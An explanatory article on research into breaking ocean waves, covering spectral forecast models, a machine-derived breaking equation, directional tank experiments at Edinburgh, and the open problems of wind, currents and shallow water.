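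Forecasters use spectra because following every crest would take far too much computing. Suppose a grid cell is 25 kilometres square and filled with 100-metre waves. With 30 points per wavelength in both directions and 320 steps per wave period, a model of the surface would need about 56 million points and 144,000 time steps to cover one hour. A spectrum with 30 frequencies and 36 directions needs 1,080 numbers for the same cell, and a spectral model can take much longer time steps.

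The breaking classifier has a similar problem. McAllister and colleagues point out that the slope of an individual wave can show that it is breaking, but cannot be used to predict breaking in a model that has no individual waves. For that, they use a quantity called global steepness, which comes from the spectrum:

S = a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + a₃k₃ + …

Each component wave contributes its amplitude a times its wavenumber k. The sum is roughly the steepest slope the components could produce if they all lined up.

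The breaking equation could still help forecasters indirectly. Researchers could use a finished wave-by-wave model to simulate thousands of random seas, record how much energy breaking removed at each frequency, and fit a new loss term to the results. The model would first need its own velocities and a way to remove energy.

Machine learning has already improved another term in these models. In February 2026, E3SM, the US Department of Energy's project for modelling the Earth system, described a neural network that calculates how waves exchange energy with one another (*Using AI to enable improved physics in an Ocean Wave model*). An exact method exists but is too slow for daily forecasts, so forecasters have relied for decades on a quick approximation that overestimates wave heights, particularly at high latitudes.

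The researchers ran WAVEWATCH III globally for two separate years and collected over four million data points. They trained the network on part of the 2010 data, then tested it inside the wave model for 2020. In some regions, its wave height errors were up to seven times smaller than those of the quick approximation. The network ran up to 136 times faster than the exact method on graphics processors and took only about 4% longer than the approximation.

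This approach is harder to apply to breaking. The network was trained to reproduce a calculation that physicists already trusted, but no such calculation exists for the energy that breaking removes from a whole sea. Two-phase simulations could provide training examples, but each would cover only a few wavelengths. McAllister and colleagues call the question of how and when waves lose energy one of the most pressing unresolved issues in wave forecasting.

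### Air, gas and spray

Climate scientists study wave breaking because it mixes air into the sea. The bubbles carry carbon dioxide and other gases into the water, and the splashes throw salt spray into the air. Themis Sapsis, who helped train neural networks to correct a wave equation in 2022, says in MIT's *Engineers use artificial intelligence to capture the complexity of breaking waves* that this mixing of air becomes important to climate prediction when multiplied over the whole ocean.

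To estimate gas exchange, scientists need to know how much air each breaker traps, how large the bubbles are and how deep they go. The breaking equation provides none of this, and a better fit to the same data would not either, because the team removed most of the splashes and cavities from the data before searching for the equation.

The equation does not predict how much air a breaking wave traps. It also does not predict energy loss, which might be used to estimate the air indirectly, since a wave that loses more energy usually traps more air. The classifier might eventually help researchers count breaking waves, and they could then multiply the count by a separate estimate of the air in each one.

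### Waves from several directions

All the waves used to derive the equation travelled in one direction, as in a narrow flume. In the ocean, waves spread out around the wind direction, and swell from a distant storm can cross waves raised by the local wind. McAllister and colleagues cite an analysis of the Mediterranean from 1979 to 2015 in which 39% of the wave spectra had two main directions, although the two directions may have been close together.

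McAllister and colleagues tested how wave direction affects breaking in a circular tank at the University of Edinburgh. The tank is 25 metres across and 2 metres deep, and 168 wavemakers around its edge can send waves in any direction. The team either spread the waves around one direction or made two groups cross at an angle. For each arrangement, they made the waves steeper in small steps until they saw breaking begin. They then recreated the steepest unbroken group and measured its surface with a grid of 64 gauges spaced ten centimetres apart.

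Waves from several directions could become much steeper before breaking. When the team increased the spread around a single direction from 0 to 50 degrees (measured as a standard deviation), the global steepness at the start of breaking doubled. For two crossing wave groups, it also doubled as the angle between them increased to about 90 degrees, then levelled off.

How the waves broke also depended on how widely their directions were spread. With little spread, the crest tumbled or curled forwards, much as it does in a flume. When waves converged from widely spread directions, they formed a standing wave, which rises and falls in place, and threw a jet straight up. Wave groups crossing at a large angle built a fast-moving ridge of water with near-vertical jets along its top.

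The speed of the ridge follows from simple wave theory. If two equal waves cross at an angle Δθ and each moves at speed c, the places where their crests meet move along the middle direction at:

c / cos(Δθ/2)

The point where the two waves cross moves faster than either wave, just as the point where scissor blades cross moves faster than the blades. The table shows the formula's results for waves with the peak frequency used in the Edinburgh tank, 0.75 per second.

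| Crossing angle | Speed of the pattern | Change from a single wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.08 m/s | None |
| 30° | 2.15 m/s | +4% |
| 90° | 2.94 m/s | +41% |
| 135° | 5.44 m/s | +161% |

The second term of the breaking equation adds only 5% to 8% for the training waves. At a crossing angle of 30 degrees, the error from ignoring direction is smaller than this, so the equation may still be a fair approximation. At 90 degrees the error is several times larger. Dividing the first term by cos(Δθ/2) would correct the speed for two equal waves, but no single factor would work for a real sea, where waves travel in many directions.

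The breaking equation cannot describe standing waves. Twice in each period, a standing wave's surface is completely flat for an instant while the water is still moving up or down. The equation would leave a flat surface flat forever, because both of its terms contain the slope. An equation for standing waves needs to include the water's velocity or some record of how the surface was moving earlier.

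From their experiments, McAllister and colleagues concluded that the steepest possible slope probably lies between 0.58 for a travelling wave and 1 for a standing wave, depending on the spread of wave directions. The classifier's fixed slope threshold of 0.63 could therefore label steep but unbroken waves in a crossing sea as breaking.

Where waves cross, they can exceed the height at which breaking begins. The team increased the input to the wavemakers to 150% of the level at which breaking began. For wave groups crossing at 135 degrees, the measured crest height rose almost 80% above its value at the start of breaking. These waves were four times as steep as comparable waves from one direction are when they begin to break. Some of the highest readings may have come from jets of water, but jets can also damage a platform, and the team warned that water striking a deck can have catastrophic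 effects.

These experiments may be useful to forecasters sooner than the breaking equation. McAllister and colleagues related the steepness at which waves start to break to a single measure of directional spread, which WAVEWATCH III and the European forecasting model ECWAM already calculate. The fit is imperfect, and it concerns when waves start to break, not how much energy they then lose.

Tang and colleagues named directional seas, where waves travel in a range of directions, as a next step. They think the same procedure would work and that the equation would need extra terms, probably including the sideways slope of the surface. They also argue that what they learned from waves travelling in one direction should still apply when the range of directions is narrow, which is consistent with the Edinburgh results.

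The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the data. Each three-dimensional simulation takes three weeks on a cluster, so another 225 would take about 13 years if run one after another. The search would also be larger, because adding the sideways velocity and all the sideways first and second derivatives would increase the number of quantities from 13 to 28. That would give about 200 times as many possible formulas of the same length as the breaking equation.

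### Wind and currents

The simulations included no wind or current, and Tang and colleagues expect both to complicate breaking in the open ocean. A steady current that is the same at every depth is easy to account for, because it carries the whole wave along. A program could add the current's speed to the wave's, as long as it used the peak frequency that someone drifting with the current would measure. A current of one metre per second in the direction of travel would add 8% to the speed of the eight-second example wave, about as much as the second term adds for the steepest training groups.

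Near the surface, however, wind often drives a thin layer of water faster than the water below. This changes the velocity in the crest in a way that simple addition can't correct. Wind also pushes on the crest, and Cao found that it can make waves break at a lower crest-front steepness. McAllister and colleagues cite other results suggesting that the largest waves in a sea break mainly because of their own properties. If so, leaving out the wind would matter less for those waves than for the short ones riding on them.

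### Waves on a beach

As a wave approaches a beach, it slows down, its wavelength shrinks and its height grows. It typically breaks when its height reaches about 80% of the water depth.

In water two metres deep, a wave with a period of eight seconds travels at 4.3 metres per second. The deep-water form of the equation's first term gives 12.5 metres per second, almost three times that speed. The depth-corrected form gives the right speed for a gentle wave, but it does not explain why the wave breaks.

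In shallow water, a wave's speed depends on the total depth, which is greater under a crest than under a trough. Suppose the water is two metres deep when still, and a wave's crest rises one metre above that level while its trough falls half a metre below. The simplest estimate of the speed is the square root of g, the acceleration due to gravity, times the total depth, which gives 5.4 metres per second at the crest and 3.8 at the trough. The crest gains on the trough ahead until the front of the wave becomes too steep.

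The second term cannot make a crest move much faster than the neighbouring trough, because it depends on the envelope, which has nearly the same height over both. With an envelope of 0.75 metres, the term would speed up both by about 0.2 metres per second. An equation for beaches would probably need a term that depends on the surface elevation itself.

Waves at beaches also plunge more often. Tang and colleagues note that the overturning of the crest and its impact on the water are more distinct stages in plunging waves, and they expect each to need separate treatment. They see shallow water as a third direction for future work and their present equation as a starting point. The potential benefit of an equation for shallow water is less clear than for deep water, because coastal engineers already have methods based on hydraulic jumps that reproduce laboratory waves well.

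Marine Technology News' *Researchers Team Up to Investigate Costal Wave Breaking* (2025) describes WAVECLIM, a project by University College London, the National Oceanography Centre and the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay. Its scientists plan to measure real coastal breakers with laser scanners, drones and pairs of cameras, train machine-learning models on the measurements, and build those models into climate models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding the work. The measurements would include the wind, currents and mixed wave directions that the simulations lack, but laser scanners and cameras record mainly the surface, so the water velocities underneath would still be missing.

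### Work at Manchester since the preprint

EqGPT's equation, published in 2025, does not address a surface-only measure of breaking strength, breaking in directional seas or shallow-water breakers, and Tang and colleagues do not appear to have published results on these yet.

Two projects at Manchester address offshore designers' needs more directly. In *PhD Studentship*, a University of Manchester advert from May 2025, Tang, Samuel Draycott and Peter Stansby proposed using symbolic machine learning to predict the shape of extreme waves more than 20 metres tall. The student would start from NewWave theory, which engineers already use to estimate the average shape of the largest waves, and search simulated data for terms that correct it for effects such as directional spread and breaking. The simulations would also allow the student to extend the theory to the velocities below the surface.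 If this worked, designers would have the quantity they most need, which the breaking equation does not provide.

The other is the doctoral project that Tang already co-supervises, "Accelerating offshore renewable energy deployment through AI models of the ocean". Tang's University of Manchester profile lists Chengyuan Hao as the student and Draycott, Benedict Rogers and Alex Skillen as the other supervisors. A university advert listing the same three supervisors is about designing offshore systems, including floating wind turbines, and may be for this project. Draycott also worked on the Edinburgh experiments, so the supervisors have experience with waves from several directions. It is unclear from the project's title whether Hao will use the breaking equation.
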